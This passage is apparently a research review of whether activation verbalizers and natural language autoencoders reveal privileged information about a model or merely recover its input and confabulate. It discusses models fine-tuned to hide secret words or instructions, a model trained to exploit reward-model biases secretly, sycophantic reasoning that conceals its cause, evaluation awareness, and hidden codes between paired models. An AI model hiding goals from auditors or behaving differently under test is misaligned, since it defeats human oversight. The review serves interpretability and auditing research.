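Most null-input controls detect text that the decoder would have written without the right activation. They are much worse at detecting false details that the decoder adds after reading part of the activation correctly. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, held in 2002 and hosted by Carl Reiner. A verbalizer might recover the awards ceremony from the activation and then supply the wrong host. Given noise or an activation from a recipe, it would not mention a ceremony, so the whole sentence would appear to come from the activation. More training does not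 necessarily solve this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) finds that unsupported details become more common as natural language autoencoders train.

The evaluation-awareness results for Claude Opus 4.6 have the same limitation. The low flag rate in real coding sessions shows that the verbalizer doesn't mention tests indiscriminately. But those sessions rarely look like benchmark problems, so they can't show whether the verbalizer adds the idea of a test when the activations contain only a benchmark's format.

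A wrong-context control can isolate a single detail. Suppose a researcher collects activations from 20 texts about different awards ceremonies, and the verbalizer names the right host for three of them. The researcher then swaps the activations among the ceremonies. If the verbalizer still gets two hosts right, because it tends to name the most famous presenters, the activations account for only one correct answer in 20. If the researcher had swapped in activations from recipes instead, the verbalizer would have named no correct hosts, and all three original correct answers would have seemed to come from the activations.

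## Whether the text says more than the input already said

A verbalizer can pass every control for guessing and still give an auditor no new information. Suppose it decodes an activation from the text about the Directors Guild awards and correctly names Carl Reiner as the host. When researchers swap in an activation from text about another ceremony, the name disappears, so the answer came from the activation. But Reiner's name was also in the text the target model had just read, and an auditor could have found it there without a verbalizer.

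This is input inversion, also known as text inversion: the verbalizer recovers the target's text from the activation and answers from that. It is hard to rule out because an activation depends on only two things:

activation = *f*(text so far, weights of the target model)

Apart from small rounding differences, the same model always produces the same activations from the same text. Someone who already has the text therefore learns nothing more about it from the activations. They can learn only about the weights, meaning what the model picked up in training and what it computes from this text. Any privileged information must be of this kind, written I(weights; activation | text) in information theory. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* draws a similar boundary. By its definition, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on matters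 that the activations reveal and the input does not, such as secrets the model learned during fine-tuning.

### How activations enter a verbalizer

With Patchscopes, for instance, researchers can ask about a currency by writing "The official currency of x" and putting a single activation, usually from the last token of a text, in place of the "x". LatentQA takes the activations from every position in the text at one layer and inserts them at the verbalizer's first layer, followed by a question. Pan and colleagues trained their verbalizer on synthetic conversations in which a system prompt (an instruction from the developer) tells an assistant how to behave, for example like a pirate. The verbalizer learned to answer questions about that behaviour.

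An activation oracle receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation. In one of the oracle's first layers, the researchers add the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the question mark:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The added vector always has the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers arrive at the same strength. *Activation Oracles* describes about a million training examples of three kinds:

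| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the words just before or after the activations |

An oracle could do well on all three tasks by recovering the input text and reasoning about it. The oracle also starts as a copy of the original model, which produces all the training activations. Training therefore doesn't reward the oracle for distinguishing the target's knowledge from its own.

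### Three sources of one answer

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person called Alice. A researcher gives the target model a text that mentions Alice, passes the activations to a verbalizer and asks for her country of origin. The answer can come from the text, from what the target knows about Alice or from what the verbalizer knows about her. To tell these apart, the researcher needs a case in which they disagree:

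| Source | Hypothetical case | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text mentions Alice's childhood in Lisbon | Portugal |
| Target's knowledge | The target learned from a biography that Alice was born in Norway | Norway |
| Verbalizer's knowledge | The verbalizer learned about a famous Canadian called Alice | Canada |

Only "Norway" would give an auditor information about the target that is not in the text. If Alice were Norwegian according to all three sources, the verbalizer would be right whichever one it used, so its accuracy would not identify the source.

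Sometimes the answer comes from the question. Li and colleagues gave a LatentQA verbalizer activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked for the official currency, adding that it must be the shekel. The answer was, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." Neutral questions had produced either the New Zealand dollar or the fifty-cent coin, depending on the wording.

### Answering without the activations

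Li and colleagues first tested whether a benchmark from earlier work on Patchscopes and LatentQA can be solved without activations. It has 3,636 items in six categories, such as the currency of a country, the sport an athlete plays and the company behind a product. The target model is given a text that mentions the country, athlete or product, and the verbalizer must supply the missing fact. An answer counts as correct if the fact appears in its first 20 tokens.

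As a baseline, the researchers gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model, with no activations. These are the average scores over the six categories:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. Running the same test on Llama one item at a time instead of in parallel raised the average to 0.49, which is still well below the text-only score.

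For Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer beat the baseline in two categories, including the athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76). A small amount of privileged information could explain the difference, but the scoring rule is a simpler explanation. An ordinary chat model often starts with a long preamble and may not reach the answer within 20 tokens, while the verbalizer has learned to answer briefly.

The target, verbalizer and baseline all started from the same weights, so all three encode the fact that New Zealand uses the dollar. The baseline does not rule out that the verbalizer read "dollar" directly from the activations. But a researcher could not tell whether it did, and an auditor could get the same answer more easily by asking the model.

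### Recovering the input first

Input inversion can explain the scores only if the activations contain enough of the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations. With the activations from every position, it recovered the benchmark texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of matching words and phrases. With a single activation, the best score was 13. The output then often kept the sentence's structure but got details wrong, as when "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

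The researchers then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which had no access to the activations. With text recovered from all positions, it averaged 0.64, matching both its average with the original text and the LatentQA verbalizer's average. With text recovered from one activation, it averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes scored 0.38 when it could try every layer of the verbalizer, but only about 0.1 with a single try.

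So input inversion is enough to produce the LatentQA verbalizer's average score and most of the Patchscopes score, but this does not prove that the verbalizers work this way. A verbalizer might go straight from the activations to "dollar" without recovering the sentence about the coin. To find out whether the target's own knowledge affects the answers, Li and colleagues needed a target and a verbalizer that had learned different facts.

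### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

The researchers invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned target models on these texts, which the verbalizers had not seen. They then gave the target model only "My name is" and the person's name, and the verbalizer had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

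There were three versions of the data. In the first, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts, and Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is made up, including the names: Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. These are the scores for the country when all the models were versions of Llama:

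| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts suit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row shows that the LatentQA verbalizer based its answers on names. The first row alone would suggest that it had found privileged information, since it scored twice as high as the text-only baseline. But when the researchers scored its answers about the shuffled target against the original, unshuffled facts, it was right about the country 94 percent of the time. The target had learned that Aziz was French, but the verbalizer's answers matched what is typical of people with such names.

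Patchscopes did better on some of the shuffled facts, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. But the usual Patchscopes test allows many attempts at each item. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model the same number of attempts, it scored 0.19 on both.

The zeros in the last row are less conclusive. The target had learned the made-up facts. When the researchers prompted it directly, its accuracy was 86 percent for countries and at least 50 percent for every other kind of fact. But a model that reads "My name is Gravos Brixuna" need not recall Brixuna's favourite sport, so the activations may have contained little about it. Even if they did contain it, a verbalizer that has never encountered the word "Zephyrball" would have trouble writing it.

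Li and colleagues partly addressed this in a larger version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. They trained a linear probe on the activations for 160 people and tested it on the other 40. The probe averaged 0.25, while always choosing the most common answer would score at least 0.1, so the activations seem to carry these facts weakly. A LatentQA verbalizer that had also been trained on the made-up world averaged 0.24.

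That verbalizer appeared to read the target about as well as the probe did, but it also averaged 0.27 when the researchers gave it activations from an ordinary Llama, which had never learned anything about the made-up world. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero. The two tests are not perfectly matched, because the first used people who were not in the verbalizer's training data, while the second included people who were. Still, the second result shows that a verbalizer can describe facts about a person that the target has never learned.

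### Verbalizers from another model family

A target and a verbalizer from different companies share no weights and are less likely to share obscure facts. Li and colleagues used Ministral to read activations from Llama. The LatentQA verbalizer's average score on the benchmark fell from 0.64 to 0.08, and Patchscopes also did poorly. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, given activations from a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral gave Japan as the dish's country of origin. Li and colleagues suggest that they may not have trained the verbalizer well enough, and they do not conclude that the approach is impossible.

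Later work supports that explanation. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter that converts activations from one model into a form that another can use. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a Qwen verbalizer with such an adapter scored 0.44 out of 1 on questions about texts given to Llama, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle built from Llama itself. These questions were about the input, so the result is not itself a better test of privileged information. But it shows that text can be recovered across model families, which makes such a test possible.

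### Secrets that are not in the text

The best evidence for privileged information comes from models that researchers have fine-tuned to keep a secret. *Activation Oracles* uses twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that play the word game Taboo. Each one has learned to give hints about a particular word, such as "gold" or "moon", without using it, and the word does not appear in the fine-tuning data. The researchers prompt the model with "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", pass the activations to an oracle that has never received activations from a fine-tuned model, and ask the oracle for the secret word.

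The oracle identified the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. The prompt doesn't contain the word, so an oracle that only recovered the prompt would not find it, and one that relied on its own knowledge would have to pick the right noun out of thousands. The verbalizer trained only on questions about system prompts also reached about 22 percent when given a single well-chosen activation, so this ability does not depend entirely on the larger training set.

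In a second task, a version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction that it must keep secret. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. This result is weaker evidence of privileged information, because the prompt contains the instruction in base64, a standard code that anyone can decode. Clever prompting of the model worked better than the oracle on this task.

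The third kind of test subtracts out the input. The researchers fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions of each model the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one version's activations from the other's. Since both versions read the same words, the difference can only reflect their weights. An oracle described this difference, and an AI agent used ten such descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning was about.

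The agent averaged 2 out of 5. A score of 2 means that it identified the general subject, such as finance or medicine, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the advice. The agent did as well as an earlier method designed for comparing models, and slightly better than questioning the models without looking inside them. In some runs the agent could also question both models, so it did not always rely on the oracle alone.

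*Activation Oracles* also repeats Li and colleagues' test with shuffled facts, using a new set of 100 invented people. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without verbalizer training to about 14 percent with the full training set. An oracle based on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but more training data made no clear difference to its accuracy. Training might also make an oracle better at guessing popular foods and sports, so the better baseline would be the same oracle reading the same names from the original model. The paper also found that the targets' knowledge was brittle, since they answered over 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions. Some oracles did better than the targets on the yes-or-no questions, so they may have extracted facts that the targets failed to use in that format.

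In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of the secret-word test. They took four models with publicly available trained autoencoders and fine-tuned three versions of each, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The verbalizers had learned to describe only the original models. All three versions of each model received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words.

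At the positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. A single mention of a word is therefore at least about four times (12 / 2.8) as likely if the word is the secret as if it isn't, and mentions at many positions are stronger evidence. If the descriptions had come only from input inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge, they would have been the same for all three models, because the text and the verbalizer were the same.

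These secrets may be unusually easy to find. A model fine-tuned heavily on one word could carry traces of it almost everywhere. *Activation Oracles* used 90 percent ordinary chat in the fine-tuning data for its Taboo models to reduce this problem, but still describes its tests as simplified and narrow. Commercial training changes a model in many ways at once, and an auditor would not know to look for a single word.

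### Activation oracles on safety tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on questions closer to those an auditor might ask. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp report that about half of the answers were too generic to check. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text.

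The researchers designed three tasks in which paraphrasing would not help, and the oracles were at or near chance on all of them:

- The target reads an arithmetic problem, and the oracle has to predict its answer before the target writes any of it. The oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- The target changes its answer to please the user, then writes reasoning that justifies the new answer and never mentions the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this from honest reasoning.
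- The target works on a logic puzzle that lacks an essential piece of information. The oracle could not identify what was confusing the target.

The arithmetic result is especially poor because the oracle did not answer correctly, even though it could have recovered the problem and done the sum itself, like the verbalizer that counts vowels. Because of that possibility, a correct answer would not have proved much about the target.

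The oracles did better at explaining why a model abandons a line of reasoning and starts again. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model restarted for a different reason. The oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations. In another test, the target was a Chinese model discussing censored topics. The oracle had learned the same censored knowledge in its own training, and that knowledge dominated its answers.

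The activations may still have contained the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The Qwen3 oracles did, however, detect a small amount of steering before it visibly affected the target's output. The text alone did not provide that information, although the researchers had added it to the activations.

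*Building Better Activation Oracles*, from June 2026, attributes part of the poor performance to how the answers are scored. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, which brings their accuracy down to chance even when they assign "Yes" a higher probability in cases where it is correct than in cases where it isn't. On a test for answers that please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The bias toward "No" cannot explain the arithmetic failure, where the answers were numbers.

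The same paper introduces AObench, a set of tests for oracles, and a better training method. For the new training questions, a language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but possibly answerable from the activations. These questions, along with activations from several layers and other changes, raised the overall score, adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The specificity score rose from 0.076 but was still only 0.205. A score for avoiding invented details reached 84.6 percent.

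In one result, the original oracle outperformed a text-only baseline. It was asked to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and its explanations scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 when it was given the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered the same question from the full text. However, a more capable reader might have learned as much from the text, and the paper acknowledges that in many settings an auditor can learn the same thing by reading the model's reasoning.

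The paper also recommends asking an oracle the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agree. In the secret-word test, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but discarded about four fifths of the items. Agreement is a good sign that the oracle isn't guessing at random, but it would not detect an oracle that guesses consistently, such as one that infers a person's country from their name or gives the same number for every sum.

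### Input recovery as a separate step

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues took a different approach with AVPO, a system that explicitly performs input inversion. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the target's text from a single activation without seeing any question. A second model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can read the reconstruction to see whether the fact was missing or the second model overlooked it.

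The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight versions of each text, and the researchers score them on how well they support correct answers and whether they preserve names and numbers. Further training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the full system scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. With a smaller inverter from the Qwen family, it scored 0.62.

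The researchers also tried AVPO on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. The earlier verbalizers invented a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, and AVPO in 10 percent. AVPO was no better at finding the real name, which it gave in 3 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 9 percent for the others. Its main advantage was that it usually omitted names it could not recover. Its final training stage also made some answers worse. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 percent, the same as guessing without any text.

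AVPO is trained only to reproduce the input, so it cannot be expected to reveal a target's secrets, but it is useful as a comparison. If a verbalizer reports something that the second model cannot work out from the reconstruction, the verbalizer may have found information other than the input's content. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that a poor reconstruction may reflect a flaw in the inverter. An auditor who has the original text should therefore use it as the baseline, since it contains anything the inverter missed.

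### Tests that can show privileged information

To show that a verbalizer has extracted privileged information, researchers have to change what the target has learned while keeping the input text and the verbalizer the same. Li and colleagues suggest two ways to do this besides training the target on invented facts. One is to use a target trained on more recent text, which covers events missing from the verbalizer's training data. The other is to collect questions that the two models answer differently, and test whether the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations.

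| Test | Does it rule out input inversion? | Does it rule out the verbalizer's own knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on questions about a text | No | No |
| Higher accuracy than a text-only model | Partly, if the text-only model is equally good at answering | Partly, under the same condition |
| Same nearby words, different earlier text | Only for the nearby words | No |
| Facts that only the target has learned | Yes, if the text gives no clue to them | Yes, if guessing is unlikely to succeed |
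| Same text and verbalizer, differently trained targets | Yes | Yes |

The third row describes the editing experiment with the Qwen3 oracles. If an oracle's answer changes when only the earlier text changes, the answer depends on more than the neighbouring words, though the auditor could still have read the earlier text.

A negative result in any of these tests means little unless a probe or another method has found the fact in the activations. The target would usually state the facts about the invented people if asked, so they are not privileged by Li and colleagues' definition. They are useful for testing a verbalizer, but an auditor would not need one to find them. The Taboo models come closer to the problem an auditor faces because they have learned not to reveal their secret word.

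The signs of evaluation awareness decoded from Claude Opus 4.6 could still come from input inversion, because a verbalizer could recover part of the prompt and recognise the benchmark itself. A first check would be to give another copy of the model the same transcripts up to the same tokens, without the activations, and ask whether the situation looks like a test. If that copy picked out the same 26 percent of problems, an auditor could have learned as much from the transcripts alone. The experiment with two copies of a model and a fictional company would be a stronger check, as long as the verbalizer does not learn about the company during its own training. If it did, it could supply the suspicion of a test itself.

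## What rebuilding an activation from its description proves

Unlike most other verbalizers, natural language autoencoders come with a check on each description, which is how accurately the second model can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic explains in its announcement of the method that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. It therefore considers a description good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction".

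The second model is an encoding model because it predicts an internal state from a description of that state's content. Neuroscientists have found several ways that accurate predictions from an encoding model can mislead.

### What encoding models add to decoding

In studies of perception, an encoding model runs in the same direction as the brain, from the stimulus to the response. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that researchers can therefore test rival theories of vision by building each into an encoding model and comparing how well the models predict responses to new images. A decoder that goes from the response back to the image cannot be a theory of this kind, because the brain does not turn its responses back into images.

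An encoding model can also show how much of a state a feature accounts for. Shen and colleagues applied one to a speech model that they had fine-tuned to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from the model's top layers better than chance. But removing information about speech sounds from the encoding model hardly changed its predictions for those layers, so speech sounds made up a negligible share of the state. Removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variation in the activations unexplained.

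A good fit does not show that the brain uses the features in the encoding model. Suppose a voxel's response to a photo is 3*a* + *o*, where *a* is 1 if the photo shows an animal and *o* is 1 if the scene is outdoors. Another researcher might describe the same photos with *u* = *a* + *o* and *v* = *a* − *o*. The formula 2*u* + *v* predicts exactly the same responses, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one pair of features over the other. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for treating a good fit as evidence for one particular set of features. Standard methods of limiting the weights reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it.

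Features that occur together cause a related problem. A voxel that responds only to faces may be predictable from clothing and furniture if they tend to appear in the same photos as faces. Even a bad model can explain a significant amount of variation, especially if it has many adjustable weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore recommend comparing several models and measuring each against the noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve given the noise in the recordings.

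The share of variation that a feature explains doesn't measure its importance to the system either, because a small part of an activation could determine what a model does next. Shen and colleagues note that their method finds only statistical associations and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an autoencoder from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted in place of one word, and writes four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which was about two thirds of the way through the model for the main Claude autoencoders. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a simple learned transformation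 turns its activation at the last token into *ĥ*, an estimate of the original activation *h*. The reconstructor never receives *h* or the text that the target model was processing.

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train both copies to reduce the squared error |*h* − *ĥ*|². They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

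Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense, because it was never trained with a later layer's activation in place of a word. So training begins with a warm start that uses text written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave Claude snippets of text that broke off at random points and asked which features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The prompt told Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". One snippet about Korean history ends with "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude explained that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. The verbalizer learns to write such answers from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the answer.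 The warm start usually produces an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no text from Claude. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the descriptions that led to the smallest reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor adapts to the descriptions it receives. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by about the same amount. The finished autoencoders reach scores of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

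The squared error does not reward readable English. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. The text stays readable, although its quality declines steadily during training.

The verbalizer thus learns to describe a model's thinking from guesses that Claude made without access to any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text and few chat transcripts for the warm start, since ordinary text involves no AI assistant whose thoughts Claude might try to guess.

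### What a score of 0.6 to 0.8 means

An fMRI encoding model may score poorly because the scanner is noisy. But researchers can copy an AI model's activations exactly, so the highest possible score for an autoencoder is close to 1. The missing 20 to 40 percent is variation in the target's activations that the description left out or the reconstructor failed to recover.

Guessing the average activation is also a very weak baseline. The system reaches about half of its final score by the end of the warm start, when the verbalizer has only learned to imitate Claude's comments on the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a more demanding comparison. A reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, reached an FVE of 0.64, while an autoencoder that read the activations at 12 positions reached about 0.8. A verbalizer could therefore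 achieve most of a good score by quoting the end of the input, so the score is little evidence of privileged information.

Verbalizers quote the text to some extent. The 12-position autoencoder's descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from it, compared with 2.8 for a standard autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found occasional verbatim quotation, and note that a verbalizer cannot copy its whole input, because descriptions are under 500 tokens and many training texts are longer. But copying the last dozen tokens would be enough for a high score.

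The score also gives little weight to information that takes up a small part of the activation. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounted for 1 percent of the variation, a description that never mentioned it could still score 0.99. Reinforcement learning would do little to keep mentions of the suspicion in the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a possible case of this. After the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less likely to reveal how the target had solved a maths problem or when a book excerpt dated from, even though reconstruction kept improving. One explanation is that details more useful for reconstruction had replaced the information an auditor would want.

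### Tests for a hidden code

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code, using the descriptions to pass on information that a human reader would not find in them. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, reordering the passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording.

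Summarising the description in two or three sentences also lowered the score substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. The researchers expected this, since both changes remove information. But if two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so some of the text that helped the reconstructor was probably untrue.

A code made of false claims could still work after translation. If a verbalizer always wrote "red" for blue cars and the reconstructor learned to read it that way, "rouge" would work nearly as well. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small autoencoders trained on stories and marketplace listings. The texts came from templates, so he knew which facts each one contained. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that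 had never trained with the verbalizer. Where a code had formed, the share of false claims that affected the score fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect.

These experiments used a small, fixed vocabulary, which may make codes easier to form. The descriptions from larger autoencoders can't consist mainly of code, because other language models extract correct information from them. Still, swapping the reconstructor is a better test than translation and is worth repeating on the autoencoders that companies use for audits.

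### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim the descriptions made about the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims that named a person or work or gave a quotation. Most false claims were related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

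The researchers compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims at the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier descriptions. This supports their advice to read for recurring themes. But the ten descriptions are not independent evidence, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and go through the same verbalizer. A false claim can recur because the verbalizer makes the same mistake each time.

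In one study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen and three co-authors retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported content and writing faults increased together as reconstruction improved. A combined measure of the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. By the end of training, the text didn't support, or contradicted, 78 to 84 percent of claims. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, the figure was 76 to 93 percent. This standard is strict, since a reasonable guess about the next sentence may also count as unsupported. The two studies used different models and different judges, so the trends need not conflict. Neither study found the decline in false claims that one would expect if training for reconstruction reliably favored true ones.

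The same descriptions were still very informative. Given only a description from one of the released autoencoders, a judge model picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. An example from Chen's team suggests how both results are possible. The text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell", and the description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they make it clear that the text is about a performer's real name, and "Gellell" and "Ellzell" resemble "Grizzell".

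Dingeto measured how much such details matter to reconstruction. For a released autoencoder based on Qwen2.5-7B, he replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and ran the reconstructor again. Changing the claim made a clear difference for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. The test misses many claims that matter, since it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. But even if it missed specific claims just as often, only about 7 percent of them would matter. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, so it depended on the gist of the description.

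Probes also recovered specific facts from these activations about three times less accurately than the gist, which suggests one cause of confabulation. The warm start trains the verbalizer to include names and quotations, as Claude did when it had the text to work from. When the activation lacks those details, the verbalizer's language prior supplies them, and reinforcement learning barely penalises the mistakes.

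### Identifying a state without explaining it

An auditor can check a claim about the input by reading the input. The more important claims are about what the model is doing, and Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction cannot verify these. A description can distinguish an activation from others without being a true account of what it does. They compare the verbalizer to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to find him but does not show what he did on the night of the crime.

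In one example, a description first identifies the state by linking it to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then explains its role by saying that the model is choosing to make bad news gentler. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, the explanation could be false without affecting the score.

The problem remains even if the explanation does affect the score. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first for apologetic wording and the second for a formal tone. The true activation is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the average activation is (0, 0). The model really is softening bad news. With invented but possible reconstructions, four descriptions might score as follows:

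| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The same, and the model is softening bad news | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| The same, and the model is judging the reader's social class | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| The same, and the model is writing a recipe | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The explanation about social class is false, but it suggests a formal tone, so it brings the rebuilt activation as close to the original as the true explanation does. Training would reward both equally. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to the explanatory part of a description. This goes further than their argument, in which explanatory words can change the reconstruction and earn credit if they bring it closer to the original activation, whether or not they are true.

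Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor partly distinguishes the two, although the researchers found it too noisy to judge single claims. But deleting a related false claim also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would be expected if only closeness mattered, as in the table, where removing the claim about social class lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.75 and removing the claim about a recipe raises it from 0.50 to 0.75. True claims would then matter more on average because they are usually closer. The deleted claims were also all about the input, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was thinking.

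Zhang and Turner (2026) test this more directly in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* They trained some autoencoders with the usual warm start and others with a warm start on deliberately bad guesses from Claude. Chen's team reports that both kinds reconstructed activations about equally well. Yet after training, only 0.7 percent of the explanations from the badly initialised autoencoders were plausible, meaning true of the text. For the normally initialised ones, the share fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. Good reconstruction therefore does not require true explanations. A reconstructor can learn to use whatever the verbalizer usually writes, so much of the truth in an explanation comes from the warm start.

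An auditing experiment shows that explanations of a model's behaviour can still be right. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases secretly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let an AI agent question this model and gave the agent an autoencoder for it. The agent could discover the hidden motive without access to the training data, because descriptions of the model's activations linked its odd behaviour to known reward-model biases.

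In this experiment, the researchers knew the true explanation because they had planted it. They also started the verbalizer from the modified model, so it already contained information about the invented study. It might have detected chocolate in a recipe and used that information to make the connection to reward models. The experiment is good evidence that autoencoders can lead auditors to the right answer, but the researchers did not use the reconstruction score to confirm that answer. The score also can't settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested, where no one knows the right answer.

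### Attempts at repair

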